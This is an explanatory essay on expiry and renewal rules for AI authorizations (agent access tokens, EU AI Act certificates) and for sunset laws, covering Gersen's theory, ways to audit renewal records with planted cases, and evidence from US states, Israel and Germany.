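# Expiry Rules for AI Authorizations: When They Hold and When Renewal Is Automatic

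## What an expiry rule is and what can happen when the date arrives

An expiry rule ends a permission or regulation on a set date or at a set event unless a person, a vote or a program renews it. Passports and parking permits end this way, as do many permissions for AI systems and some laws about AI.

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. When a user lets an agent into a company's file store, the agent's software receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents with every request. The token stops working after a set time. A contributor to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, writes on the blog of the vendor Arcade.dev that such a token might last 15 minutes, "maybe an hour".

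Official approvals run for longer. Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a face recognition system in the EU may need a certificate from an independent assessment body. The certificate lasts at most four years, and the company has to seek an extension to keep it longer. Laws can also set end dates. In 2023 France let its police use AI to analyze camera footage at large public events, in a trial due to end in March 2025.

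For all of these, we can ask whether authority stops if nobody acts and whether renewal involves a fresh look at the evidence. People often treat the two as one question, but a rule can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Terms

An authorization is a permission for an AI system, or for people using one, to do something not otherwise allowed. It may be a software grant, an official approval or a law. Security engineers use the word more narrowly to mean checking whether policy allows a requested action, as distinct from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.

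The term of an authorization or rule is how long it is valid before it needs renewal. A standing permission has no term and stays valid between tasks.

A sunset clause is an expiry rule inside a law or regulation. *There Goes the Sun*, an introduction from West Virginia University's Knee Center, distinguishes clauses that end a single statute from general sunset laws, which put whole agencies on a schedule of review and renewal. A review clause is weaker than either because it only requires an evaluation of the law by a certain date, and the law continues whatever the result.

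An expiry rule holds when the authorization ends on its expiry date unless it is renewed after a reassessment. A reassessment is an examination of current evidence by someone with the power to refuse renewal.

### Eight outcomes

Renewal and refusal are only two of the things that can happen at the date. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Example | Authority after the date? | Reassessment? |
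|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse by decision | A city council reads the error reports on its camera software and votes to let the permit end. | No | Usually |
| Lapse by neglect | The clerk who files renewals leaves, and a hospital's permit for a triage tool runs out. | No | No |
| Renewal after reassessment | An assessor retests a hiring tool and extends its certificate once the maker has fixed two faults. | Yes | Yes |
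| Unreviewed renewal | A manager renews forty agent permissions with one click and opens none of them. | Yes | No |
| Tacit renewal | A regulator has 60 days to object to continued use of a delivery robot, and the 60 days pass. | Yes | No |
| Bridging extension | The test laboratory is running late, so the ministry adds six months to a permit. | Yes, for a while | Not yet |
| Conversion to permanent | A legislature strikes the end date from its law on chatbots in schools. | Yes, with no further date | Sometimes |
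| Revival after a lapse | An agent loses access to payroll on Friday, and an administrator restores it on Monday after complaints. | Yes, after a gap | Sometimes |

Tacit renewal is a kind of unreviewed renewal. It has its own row because it happens without anyone doing anything, whereas the manager with the forty permissions had to click.

One law can go through several of these outcomes in turn. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen records that Congress gave expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, a three-month renewal in late 2005 and then renewed most of them in March 2006. The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, despite bills to make it permanent. Congress can also repeal a law before its expiry date, as it did when it repealed the five-year Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years.

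### Stopping without reassessing, and the reverse

The access token is the clearest case of authority that expires on schedule without anyone reviewing it. Usually, the agent's software first sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves. The authorization server then issues an access token and may also issue a refresh token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server that receives an expired access token to return an error. The agent's software can then exchange the refresh token for a new access token and resume work.

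Each token therefore expires on schedule, though the user took part only once. This is deliberate, because a short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, and Arcade.dev describes the alternative, a fresh login every 15 minutes, as "miserable". But a token can be refreshed without any check on whether the task is finished or the user still wants it done. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may still be valid after the task is complete, or may expire in the middle of one and force a new authorization that does not re-establish its purpose. The lack of a check matters more for agents than for ordinary apps because agents can keep operating long after the user's first interaction, as Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

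The same structure appears one level up in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that run on a schedule, when no user is present and the organization's policies may have changed since the last run. It proposes a long-lived "standing delegation" from the human owner, which cannot access any system and is used only to create a short-lived permission for each run. If the delegation has no end date, the arrangement as a whole is a standing permission, even if each short-lived permission expires on time. Anyone judging an expiry rule for agents therefore has to check when the longest-lived credential in the chain ends.

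*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes permissions depend on conditions instead of dates. Agents could hold default standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks, and the system would cancel their tokens immediately if a reputation score fell suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behavior. This checks current evidence more often than an expiry date would, but the permission continues for as long as the monitors flag nothing, even if they are measuring the wrong thing.

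Review clauses fail in the opposite way, because they require an examination but leave the law in force if nobody acts on it. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, examined 34 laws that the EU adopted between July 2014 and the end of 2016 in four policy areas, and found that 32 had a review clause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, routinely sent its finished reviews to the Parliament and the Council, which make the laws, but they seldom responded directly. Such a review is not a reassessment in the strict sense, since only the lawmakers can end the law and they do not have to read the review. The auditors also found that the three institutions had no agreed definition of a review clause, so the same words might call for a full evaluation or a short report on implementation.

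Texas combines a review with automatic expiry. As the Knee Center describes the process, a state agency evaluates itself, the staff of a Sunset Advisory Commission analyze it independently, and the commission holds hearings and makes recommendations. If the legislature then does nothing, the agency closes.

### Gersen's case for temporary decisions

Most of the later argument starts from the theory in Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, since a legislature can end either one early or keep it indefinitely. Opponents of a permanent law must get a repeal past committees, two chambers and a possible veto, and supporters of a temporary law must get a renewal past the same obstacles. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so an end date moves the harder job from those who want a policy gone to those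 who want it to continue.

The main benefit he sees is that lawmakers who decide in stages can make the second decision with all the information they had at the first, plus whatever has come to light since. If the first decision had a real chance of being wrong, two stages are more likely than one to arrive at the right policy. People also tend to overestimate a danger that has just become vivid, and a temporary law lets a legislature respond without committing itself for decades to a judgment it made in alarm. The idea goes back at least to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would force Congress to deliberate and vote again in public view.

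The benefit of an end date depends on how uncertain the first decision was. If that decision was probably right, an end date helps little, and it means that supporters have to pass the same law twice and opponents get a scheduled chance to defeat it.

Gersen works through the cost of passing it twice. Leave aside the effort of defending a law between votes. A temporary law is then cheaper overall only if

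first enactment + δᵏ × second enactment < enactment of a permanent law,

where k is the number of years to the end date and δ, a number below 1, is the weight people give to a cost that falls one year later. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass and a three-year law takes 80, then 80 again at renewal. The three-year law comes out cheaper only for people who discount the future by more than a third every year. Short terms therefore usually cost more to enact. Some of that comes back between votes, because few people will spend effort repealing a law that is about to end anyway, and Gersen concludes that the total could go either way.

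The objection critics raise most readily is that expiry dates encourage lobbying. James Madison, answering Thomas Jefferson's proposal that all laws expire after 19 years, feared a burst of faction and bargaining around each date. Gersen doubts that lobbying increases as the date approaches, but suggests that temporary laws may attract more groups to lobby. A law that yields a benefit v each year is worth v/(1 − δ) to its beneficiaries if it lasts forever, where δ is the yearly discount factor. If δ is 0.9, that is 10v, compared with 2.71v for a law that is certain to end after three years. Interest groups will pay less for the temporary law, so groups that could not have afforded a permanent one can seek it. Waste may rise because more groups take part. Gersen calls this reasoning highly speculative.

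The harm to people who live under the rule is more plausible. People behave differently when they expect a law to end. A temporary tax break leads them to make transactions earlier, before it expires, so it looks more effective than a permanent one would. A temporary duty that is expensive to meet has the opposite effect. A developer that expects a two-year testing requirement to lapse has little reason to build a testing team, so at renewal the requirement will seem to have achieved nothing. Lawmakers who trust such evidence will wrongly extend some rules and drop others.

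Gersen's own test case gave his theory mixed support. After September 11, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. In 2005 it renewed the program with somewhat tighter terms and a new end date, which looks like learning. But Gersen had also argued that lobbyists who must return for a renewal have reason to be honest the first time. Insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, even though insurance interests had sought similar federal backing for natural disasters in each of the three preceding Congresses. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of the theory.

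Kysar (2011) rejects the optimistic view more broadly, denying that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *Lasting Legislation* argues that Congress polices itself through weak rules of its own making, so political pressure blocked in one place shifts to another, and legislators who want to get around a sunset can. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, accept this for tax law but think she extends it too far to other areas. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because Kysar's mechanism requires a renewer who is under pressure to say yes, and the strength of that pressure varies a good deal between a tax break, a safety certificate and an agent's access to a mailbox.

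### Why AI pulls both ways

Staged decisions are useful when the future is uncertain, and much about AI is. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. An approval given at the start of that period relied on a guess about what agents would later be able to access. The kind of evidence involved also favors short terms, up to a point. Gersen expects lawmakers to learn the most from temporary laws when the knowledge comes from outside, as with scientific research, and the least when it is about how people respond to the law itself. Findings about what AI systems can do will emerge whether or not a rule is temporary, but an end date distorts the evidence of how companies comply with the rule.

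The same speed makes each review more work, because test results for last year's model are only a limited guide to its replacement and the examiner has to redo much of the analysis. The evidence may also not exist yet. Commission guidance described by the European Court of Auditors calls for at least three full years of data before an EU law is evaluated. A two-year AI rule would reach its end date before that evaluation could properly begin, while a five-year rule would leave time for it but might by then govern systems that nobody had in mind when it was written.

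User attention limits how often an agent's authorization can be renewed. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking too often causes fatigue and leads to broad "remember my approval" grants, so a term that is too short can push people into creating a standing permission. Their remedies include limits on the number of uses and cancellation triggered by events. For instance, an operator could end an agent's permission only when the underlying model changes. Models change so often that this may still amount to a short term.

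## How to tell whether an expiry rule has held

The first step in judging an expiry rule from its records is to list every authorization that reached its expiry date in some period. The list has to start from what the issuer granted, because an export of the agent permissions active today will show only the ones somebody renewed. It is safer to take, say, every permission granted in 2025 with a one-year term and find out what happened to each, including any that the holder gave up early.

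Each entry then gets one of the eight outcomes in the earlier table. A conversion to permanent status or a revival counts for the rule if a reassessment came first, and against it otherwise.

Bridging extensions are easy to mistake for renewals. The European Ombudsman explains that under EU pesticide law, the Commission must extend an ingredient's approval if it is likely to expire before the renewal procedure ends and the delay is beyond the producer's control. In 2018 the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe complained that the Commission was doing this systematically. Recording each extension as a renewal would imply that a review had been finished when it had not. It also helps to add up the extensions, because five one-year extensions amount to a five-year renewal without a review.

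Lapses can be partial. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the US government obtain business records in intelligence investigations, expired on March 15, 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) notes that the law then went back to its 1998 wording, except for certain investigations and offenses that predated the expiry. The government still filed three applications for business records in 2025. An entry marked "lapsed" should therefore state what authority remained.

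### What to check in the files

For each renewal, the first check is whether anyone gathered evidence before deciding. The newest evidence should date from after the previous approval and before the decision, and it should have reached someone with the power to refuse. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US surveillance for foreign intelligence, keeps records that make this check possible. Its then presiding judge, Walton (2013), told senators that a staff attorney writes up the weaknesses of each application. The court keeps that analysis and the judge's notes so a judge who later handles a renewal request can read both.

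The next step is to compare the old terms with the new ones. A narrower scope, a shorter term or an added reporting duty is fairly good evidence that somebody read the file, because an automatic renewal copies the old terms. It is not conclusive, since a regulator can paste the same new paragraph into every permit. Unchanged terms can also follow a real review, because sometimes the right decision is to renew without changes.

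The final check is whether the reviewer has ever refused anything. Judging the rule by its renewal rate is a mistake.

### Why the renewal rate is weak evidence

Let p be the share of authorizations that ought to end, d the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good ones that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Correct refusals then make up pd of the total and mistaken refusals (1 − p)f. The reviewer renews the rest:

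renewal rate = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 permissions should end, so p is 0.02, and for now that the reviewer never refuses a good one. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad permissions refuses about three, renews 99.7% of the total, and lets about 17 bad ones through. A reviewer who catches 89% refuses about 18, renews 98.2%, and lets about two through. The two catch rates come from a study of approval prompts in a coding agent, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are only illustrative here, because the study did not cover renewals.

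The second reviewer renews an eighth as many bad permissions as the first, but their renewal rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. When few permissions should end, even a perfect reviewer renews nearly all permissions. The other quantities change in the last two rows of this table.

| Reviewer of 1,000 permissions | Ought to end | Share caught (d) | Good ones refused | Renewal rate | Bad ones renewed |
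|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20 | 13.6% | 0 | 99.7% | about 17 |
| Careful | 20 | 89% | 0 | 98.2% | about 2 |
| Careless and arbitrary | 20 | 13.6% | 15 | 98.2% | about 17 |
| Careful, with few bad cases | 3 | 89% | 0 | 99.7% | fewer than 1 |

A renewal rate alone doesn't show how well permissions were reviewed. A careful reviewer could renew 98.2% of them, but so could a careless one whose rejections include 15 sound permissions. A rate of 99.7% is possible whether 17 bad permissions survived or almost none did.

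The renewal rate is more useful with an outside estimate of p, the share of permissions that should end. Correct refusals cannot exceed total refusals, so d, the share of those permissions that the reviewer refuses to renew, is at most (1 − renewal rate)/p. Suppose an auditor examines a random sample of a department's permissions shortly before they expire and finds that 5% should end. If the department then renews 99% of its permissions, its reviewer is catching at most a fifth of those that should end.

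A record with no refusals needs similar care. With p at 2% and d at 89%, each permission has a 1.8% chance of refusal. A reviewer that good would refuse nothing in 40 renewals about half the time, but in 250 renewals only about 1% of the time. So 40 renewals in a row are no cause for alarm, but 250 are, unless there is reason to think bad cases are much rarer than 2%. For a single law that has come up for renewal twice, the count is nearly worthless, and the judgment has to rest on the evidence and the changes in terms.

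### Planting cases that ought to fail

A tester can measure d directly by planting cases that deserve refusal in the renewal queue and counting how many the reviewer refuses. For an agent, the planted case might be a permission whose file shows that the project closed in March and the owner has left the company. Planting sound cases in the same way gives an estimate of f. The tester must also ensure that a wrong approval does no harm, for instance by changing only what the reviewer sees.

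The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programs for Congress, has used this method for years. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers and applied for the government's energy-efficiency label for 20 products that did not exist. The program certified 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that it approved within 30 minutes. It refused two and had not ruled on the other three when the investigation ended.

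The test also helped locate the fault. Energy Star did not verify the energy data that manufacturers reported, and it required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. GAO found that the controls worked in two of those four cases, where the program required verification by a specific firm it had chosen. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the program responded by revamping its standards and certification process.

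GAO followed planted cases through a renewal date in its tests of the federal Marketplace, where Americans buy subsidized health insurance. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015) reports that the Marketplace approved 11 of 12 fictitious people who applied online or by phone for 2014, although GAO deliberately withheld required documents for seven of the 11. The Marketplace then automatically re-enrolled all 11 for 2015. It later ended coverage for six, citing missing documents, but GAO got five of the six reinstated. If the testers had stopped counting at the six terminations, they might have concluded that the control was slow but working, so planted cases need to stay in place long enough for testers to see whether terminated cases are revived.

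The problem persisted. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the Marketplace approved 19 of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, and 18 still had coverage that September. In a smaller test in late 2024, the Marketplace notified one fictitious applicant that it had verified their income from submitted documents, although GAO had submitted none. An auditor who relied on the file would have recorded that evidence was gathered, which is a good reason to open some of the underlying documents.

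### What planted cases can miss

GAO warns that its Marketplace results do not generalize to all applicants. One problem is the small number of cases. A reviewer who catches a quarter of bad cases on average would refuse two or fewer out of 20 about one time in eleven, so 20 planted cases can distinguish a terrible reviewer from a good one but not from a mediocre one. The result also covers only the faults the tester thought to plant and the controls the cases passed through. Energy Star officials pointed to tests on products already in stores, but GAO had not examined those tests.

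Planting bad cases can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Planted cases make bad ones more common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they did before it.

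Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect with students who searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, the researchers added displays that always contained a target, and 80% of these contained the same letter. Students' detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter went from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Searching for letters is very different from reading renewal files, but if the pattern carries over, a reviewer who keeps meeting planted permissions with departed owners will get better at spotting departed owners and hardly any better at spotting excessive access, so the measured catch rate would overstate how well the reviewer spots problems in general.

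Evidence on whether planting also raises f is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection but also increased false alarms. A tester should therefore track wrongful refusals before and during the test.

Airports plant cases continuously. Many countries require a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. A second reviewer may work as well as planted cases for catching more bad cases, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases (catch trials) did not improve sensitivity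 over having two people screen. A second review of a random sample of real renewals would also provide an estimate of p, which planted cases cannot.

Planting a permission that should lapse, to see whether it is renewed, suits queues of similar permissions. The method can't be used on a legislature, because nobody can put a bad law up for renewal as a test. Where a program renews everything automatically, a single planted case may be enough to reveal it.

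### Two distortions in the count

Holders of an authorization know when it expires. A company that expects to fail its review may fix the fault, request a narrower authorization, or give the authorization up. Fewer bad cases then reach the reviewer, so the renewal rate rises even though the rule is working.

An approval rate can depend heavily on what is counted, as the surveillance court's figures show. These figures cover applications in general, not only renewals. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance. The federal courts' administrative office includes physical searches and counts proposed applications, which the government normally has to submit at least seven days ahead. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 (61%) as asked, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

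Walton explained in 2013 that the approval rate of over 99% often cited in the press left out applications that the government changed or held back, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. Over three months that year, 24.4% of matters changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. He conceded that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court alone had caused them, could be a judgment call. Anyone counting changes made before a renewal date will face the same difficulty.

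The EU's review of older pesticides, which began in 1993, is a starker case. About 1,000 active ingredients were on the market, and producers had to submit evidence for each one they wanted to keep selling. According to a news item posted by IATP, a US farm policy institute, about 67% dropped out because producers submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. Only about 70 left the market after failing an evaluation, and roughly 260 stayed on it. In total, nearly three quarters of the ingredients left the market, although reviewers rejected only about 7% of the original 1,000, or about a fifth of those they fully evaluated.

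Some of the 740 chemicals removed during the review may have been safe, since a producer may abandon a safe ingredient when the studies would cost more than the sales bring in. This has the same effect as a wrongful refusal, but it does not appear in f because no reviewer made the decision. To distinguish safe ingredients from dangerous ones among those abandoned, an evaluator has to ask former holders why they left or examine a sample of what they gave up.

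The other distortion comes from measures that nobody meant to keep. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) separates the political uses of temporary laws from their use as a regulatory tool suited to particular situations. A law written for a temporary situation may end simply because the situation has passed. Likewise, an agent's permission to book one flight lapses after the booking without anyone having judged the agent.

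Suppose a city's register shows that 100 permits for AI cameras reached their expiry dates and 60 lapsed. If those 60 were for single concerts and football matches, and the city renewed the other 40 without reviewing them, the rule failed every time somebody wanted to keep using the cameras, even though most permits lapsed. The register should therefore note, for each lapse, whether the holder still wanted the authority when the date arrived.

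## How often temporary laws lapse, get extended or get reassessed

Few researchers have had such a complete register of temporary laws. The longest record comes from the US states, where legislatures began setting expiry dates for whole agencies in 1976, many of them small boards that license an occupation. Records of individual temporary laws are scarcer, and two recent studies measure economic growth and public support rather than what happened at the expiry date.

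### The American states from 1976

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after the local chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, grew frustrated trying to reform the state's regulators. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, lists four states that adopted such laws in 1976, 19 more in 1977 and 36 in all by the end of 1981.

The best early count also comes from Common Cause, which surveyed the officials who ran sunset reviews in 35 states for *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982). All 35 replied. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. Stephens had outcomes for about 1,130 of them. Legislatures had ended 18% of these, changed 38% and kept 44% with little or no change. Arkansas skews these figures because it considered 225 agencies in 1979 and 1981 and kept a very large number as they were. Without Arkansas's reviews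 from those two years, the shares are 21% ended, 44% changed and 35% kept.

The people who ran the reviews were reporting to a group that had promoted the reviews, so their answers may be somewhat too favorable. Some of the agencies that legislatures ended were already inactive, so closing them removed outdated law but took no authority away from anyone. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning.

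Whether the surviving agencies were reassessed depended on the state. About three quarters of the states required an evaluation of every agency. Among the 17 that reported staff time, a typical review took about 500 hours, but three states averaged under 100. In 1977, Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each, and it repeated the process in 1978. Florida's legislators reviewed 62 regulatory statutes between 1978 and 1980 and renewed none unchanged. They ended 13, substantially changed 37 and made minor changes to 12.

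Stephens found that states spending more staff time on each review ended a larger share of agencies. Closer review may turn up more reasons to end an agency, though states may also have spent longer on agencies they already expected to close.

Stephens estimates that legislatures accepted about 69% of the evaluators' recommendations. When they didn't, the usual reason was pressure from professional associations, which officials in five of every eight states mentioned. Such pressure led North Carolina to weaken its sunset law. In 1981 the boards that oversee the state's lawyers and doctors came up for review, and both professions objected to the sunset commission's recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination, leaving only a duty to review certain boards.

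### Fewer closures after the first reviews

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset review had stopped using it. Richard Kearney, whose survey from that year is quoted in McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002), attributed this to the money and time reviews took, intensive lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that more agencies had not closed. South Carolina kept its program until 1998, when the legislature found that reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

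For 2002, McMurtry counted at least 18 states with an active sunset law, at least 13 with a repealed or inactive one, and 13 that never had one. The other six were hard to classify, mostly because they had replaced or heavily modified their sunset laws but still reviewed agencies regularly.

Agency closures also slowed. Stephens counted more than 200 by 1981. Daniels cites the same report but gives 271, perhaps by applying the 18% to all the agencies reviewed, including those whose outcome was unknown. Kearney put the total at about 325 by January 1989. On these figures, the states closed at least 200 agencies in the first five or six years and at most about 125 in the next seven.

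Part of the drop must come from states that had stopped reviewing. The first reviews may also have cleared out a backlog of useless boards, leaving less for later reviews to remove. Closures did not necessarily shrink the government. Daniels reports that Florida ended 90 agencies after 1978 and created 104 new ones.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects later results from 11 states, covering 505 reviews between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws they reviewed, or 21%. More than half of the reviews came from Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees and ended 79 of 274. The other ten states ended 11% of what they reviewed, and four of them ended nothing.

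### Sunset review as bargaining

If the aim is to close agencies, ending one in nine is a small result for reviews that can take thousands of hours. Baugus and Bose began with the cynical explanation that legislators use the threat of closure to collect donations and favors from the regulated professions. They reasoned that partisan committees with party leaders on them would offer the most opportunity for this. Of 25 states with usable information, only one had both a committee more partisan than its legislature and leaders involved in the process. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and they do not rule the explanation out.

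They prefer an explanation based on the balance of power between legislature and governor. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor's administration runs it, and over time the agency drifts toward what the governor wants. The legislature could cut the agency's budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department, and few people would believe a threat to defund all of it. In all but three states, legislators also work part-time or for part-time pay, so they know less about the agency than the people running it.

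An expiry date lets the legislature single out one agency. That agency closes if there is no agreement, so the governor and the agency's supporters have to offer the legislature something in return for renewal. On this account, the legislature needs to let agencies close only often enough to keep the threat believable. Texas, for instance, let its dental licensing board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

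Daniels offers some support for this, finding that states that were usually slow to adopt new policies tended to adopt sunset laws early, by two of his three measures. He suggests that states with highly professional legislatures had less need for the extra leverage that sunset laws provide.

Renewal rates cannot test the bargaining theory, because a legislature that bargains hard and one that approves everything will both renew most agencies. Stephens's finding that legislatures changed about four in ten agencies suggests that renewal was not always automatic. But legislators can bargain without examining evidence. A committee can demand an extra seat on a licensing board without asking whether the license protects the public. Changed terms are therefore weaker evidence of a reassessment when they come from a legislature than from an office that handles permits.

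### When the board closes but the rule stays

Counts of closed agencies can also overstate how much authority ended. Maryland closed its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, because too few practitioners remained to justify an independent board. It then gave the work to a new committee under the State Board of Nursing, so electrologists were still regulated even though the board was counted as closed.

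Researchers who count the licensing requirements themselves find very few removals. Occupational licensing directly affects nearly 30% of US workers. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) looked for cases of states abolishing a license altogether, and they describe recent attempts to abolish groups of licenses as "almost uniformly unsuccessful". According to the Cato Institute, they found eight licenses that state legislatures had abolished in 40 years. Efforts to restore four of the eight soon followed.

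That count seems inconsistent with Stephens's account of Florida, where the first round of reviews alone ended the laws regulating shorthand reporters, yacht brokers, sanitarians and watchmakers. Some of those laws may have required something less than a license, or the later count may have been incomplete. Even if the true number is several times eight, it is small compared with the hundreds of agencies that sunset laws closed.

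### Temporary laws in Israel

Legislators usually expect a state agency to last and give it an expiry date mainly to force a review, but they often write temporary laws for situations they expect to end. This may be why the Israeli record looks so different.

Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, though scholars have commonly assumed that most such laws are extended. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, for example, describes most American sunset legislation as "rubber-stamped for extension". That seems too harsh even for the American agencies, at least in the early years, since Stephens found that fewer than half of them continued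 unchanged.

Bar-Siman-Tov's full study, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), tests the popular idea that legislatures use temporary laws to experiment and learn. He concludes that Israeli practice challenges this idea, and he does not see his results as a success for evidence-based lawmaking.

*The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020), a news report, draws on later research by Bar-Siman-Tov and two colleagues, who found 68 temporary Israeli laws whose wording left it unclear how long they would remain in force. An auditor could not tell whether such a law had lapsed on time. Bar-Siman-Tov told the reporter that Knesset members sometimes receive data about a law only on the morning they debate its extension, and that they find it easy to reapprove a law.

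One temporary rule let security guards take their work guns home after their shifts. The public security minister had extended it repeatedly for five years without needing anyone else's consent, and campaigners against it said that nobody had collected data on its effects. If they were right, the rule was renewed without review. By November 2020, the use of temporary laws had spread well beyond unusual cases. Of the 74 laws the Knesset had passed since taking office that March, during a pandemic and a political crisis, 50 were temporary.

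### Why supporters of a rule often win at the expiry date

Some German states went further than Israel and put a general five-year limit on their laws and regulations. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, compared the German experience with that of the EU and nine other countries. It concluded that expiry dates and review clauses had so far done little to reduce the burden of regulation.

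Their explanation challenges Gersen's argument that an end date gives the harder job to those who want a policy to continue. Formally it does, but a rule already in force has supporters in the ministry that wrote it, the agency that applies it and the groups that benefit from it. These supporters know the subject and can organize quickly, and an approaching expiry date gives them a reason to. Officials whose job is to cut regulation in general have no comparable allies. The behavior of North Carolina's lawyers and doctors largely fits this explanation.

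Wegrich and colleagues also found that evaluations focus more on whether a rule achieves its purpose, such as safer workplaces, than on what it costs the people who must comply. They see this as a failing because they judge expiry dates by how much regulation those dates remove. But an expiry rule also holds when a serious evaluation finds a safety rule useful and leads to its renewal. Their verdict of "limited effects" therefore doesn't show how many of the renewed rules were properly reviewed.

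### The claim that sunset laws raise growth

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much more favorable claim in "An Iridescent Sunset" (*Journal of Regulatory Economics*, 2025). They used data on the US states from 1963 to 2022 and separated three types of sunset that earlier researchers had lumped together. Agency-based sunsets close agencies, and rule-based sunsets end individual regulations. In executive-led sunsets, as in Idaho, the executive branch resets the state's rules.

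One method, a staggered difference-in-differences analysis, compares how a state's economy changed after it adopted a sunset law with how other states' economies changed over the same years, allowing for different adoption dates. The other, the synthetic control method, compares a single state with a mix of other states, weighted so that the mix tracks the state's economy before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and the mix after adoption.

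Quandt reports for the Archbridge Institute that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60% for agency-based sunsets. Among the rule-based sunsets, Tennessee's stands out, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person after 1991. New regulations there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but statistically inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge.

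Results also varied considerably within the agency-based group. Some early adopters showed large gains, but the estimates for other groups of states were small or negative. When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller.

It is very hard to believe that sunset laws caused a 27% gain over ten years. That would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, enough to more than double the growth rate of a state growing at 2%. Only six states in Stephens's survey could put a substantial figure on what sunset review had saved, and the largest was $4.5 million, in Tennessee. Reviews can help an economy in ways that don't show up in a state budget, as when Florida's led to the deregulation of trucking. But most of the reviewed bodies were small boards, and closing some of them is unlikely to have produced $9,000 a person. Baugus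 and Bose also cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found no statistically significant difference in government spending between states with and without sunset laws.

A more likely explanation is that the economies of the states that adopted sunset laws were already on a different path from those of the other states. According to Daniels's list, Alaska, Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana, New Mexico and Wyoming all adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, when high oil prices benefited oil-producing states. Michigan, Ohio and New York, with their older industries, had not adopted one by 1982. Unless the statistical comparison completely removed that difference, some of the oil boom's benefits would appear to come from sunset laws. The smaller effect among well-matched states also supports this explanation.

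Quandt also has a stake in the answer, because he is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws and set out its proposals in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). The data and code are public, so other economists can check the work.

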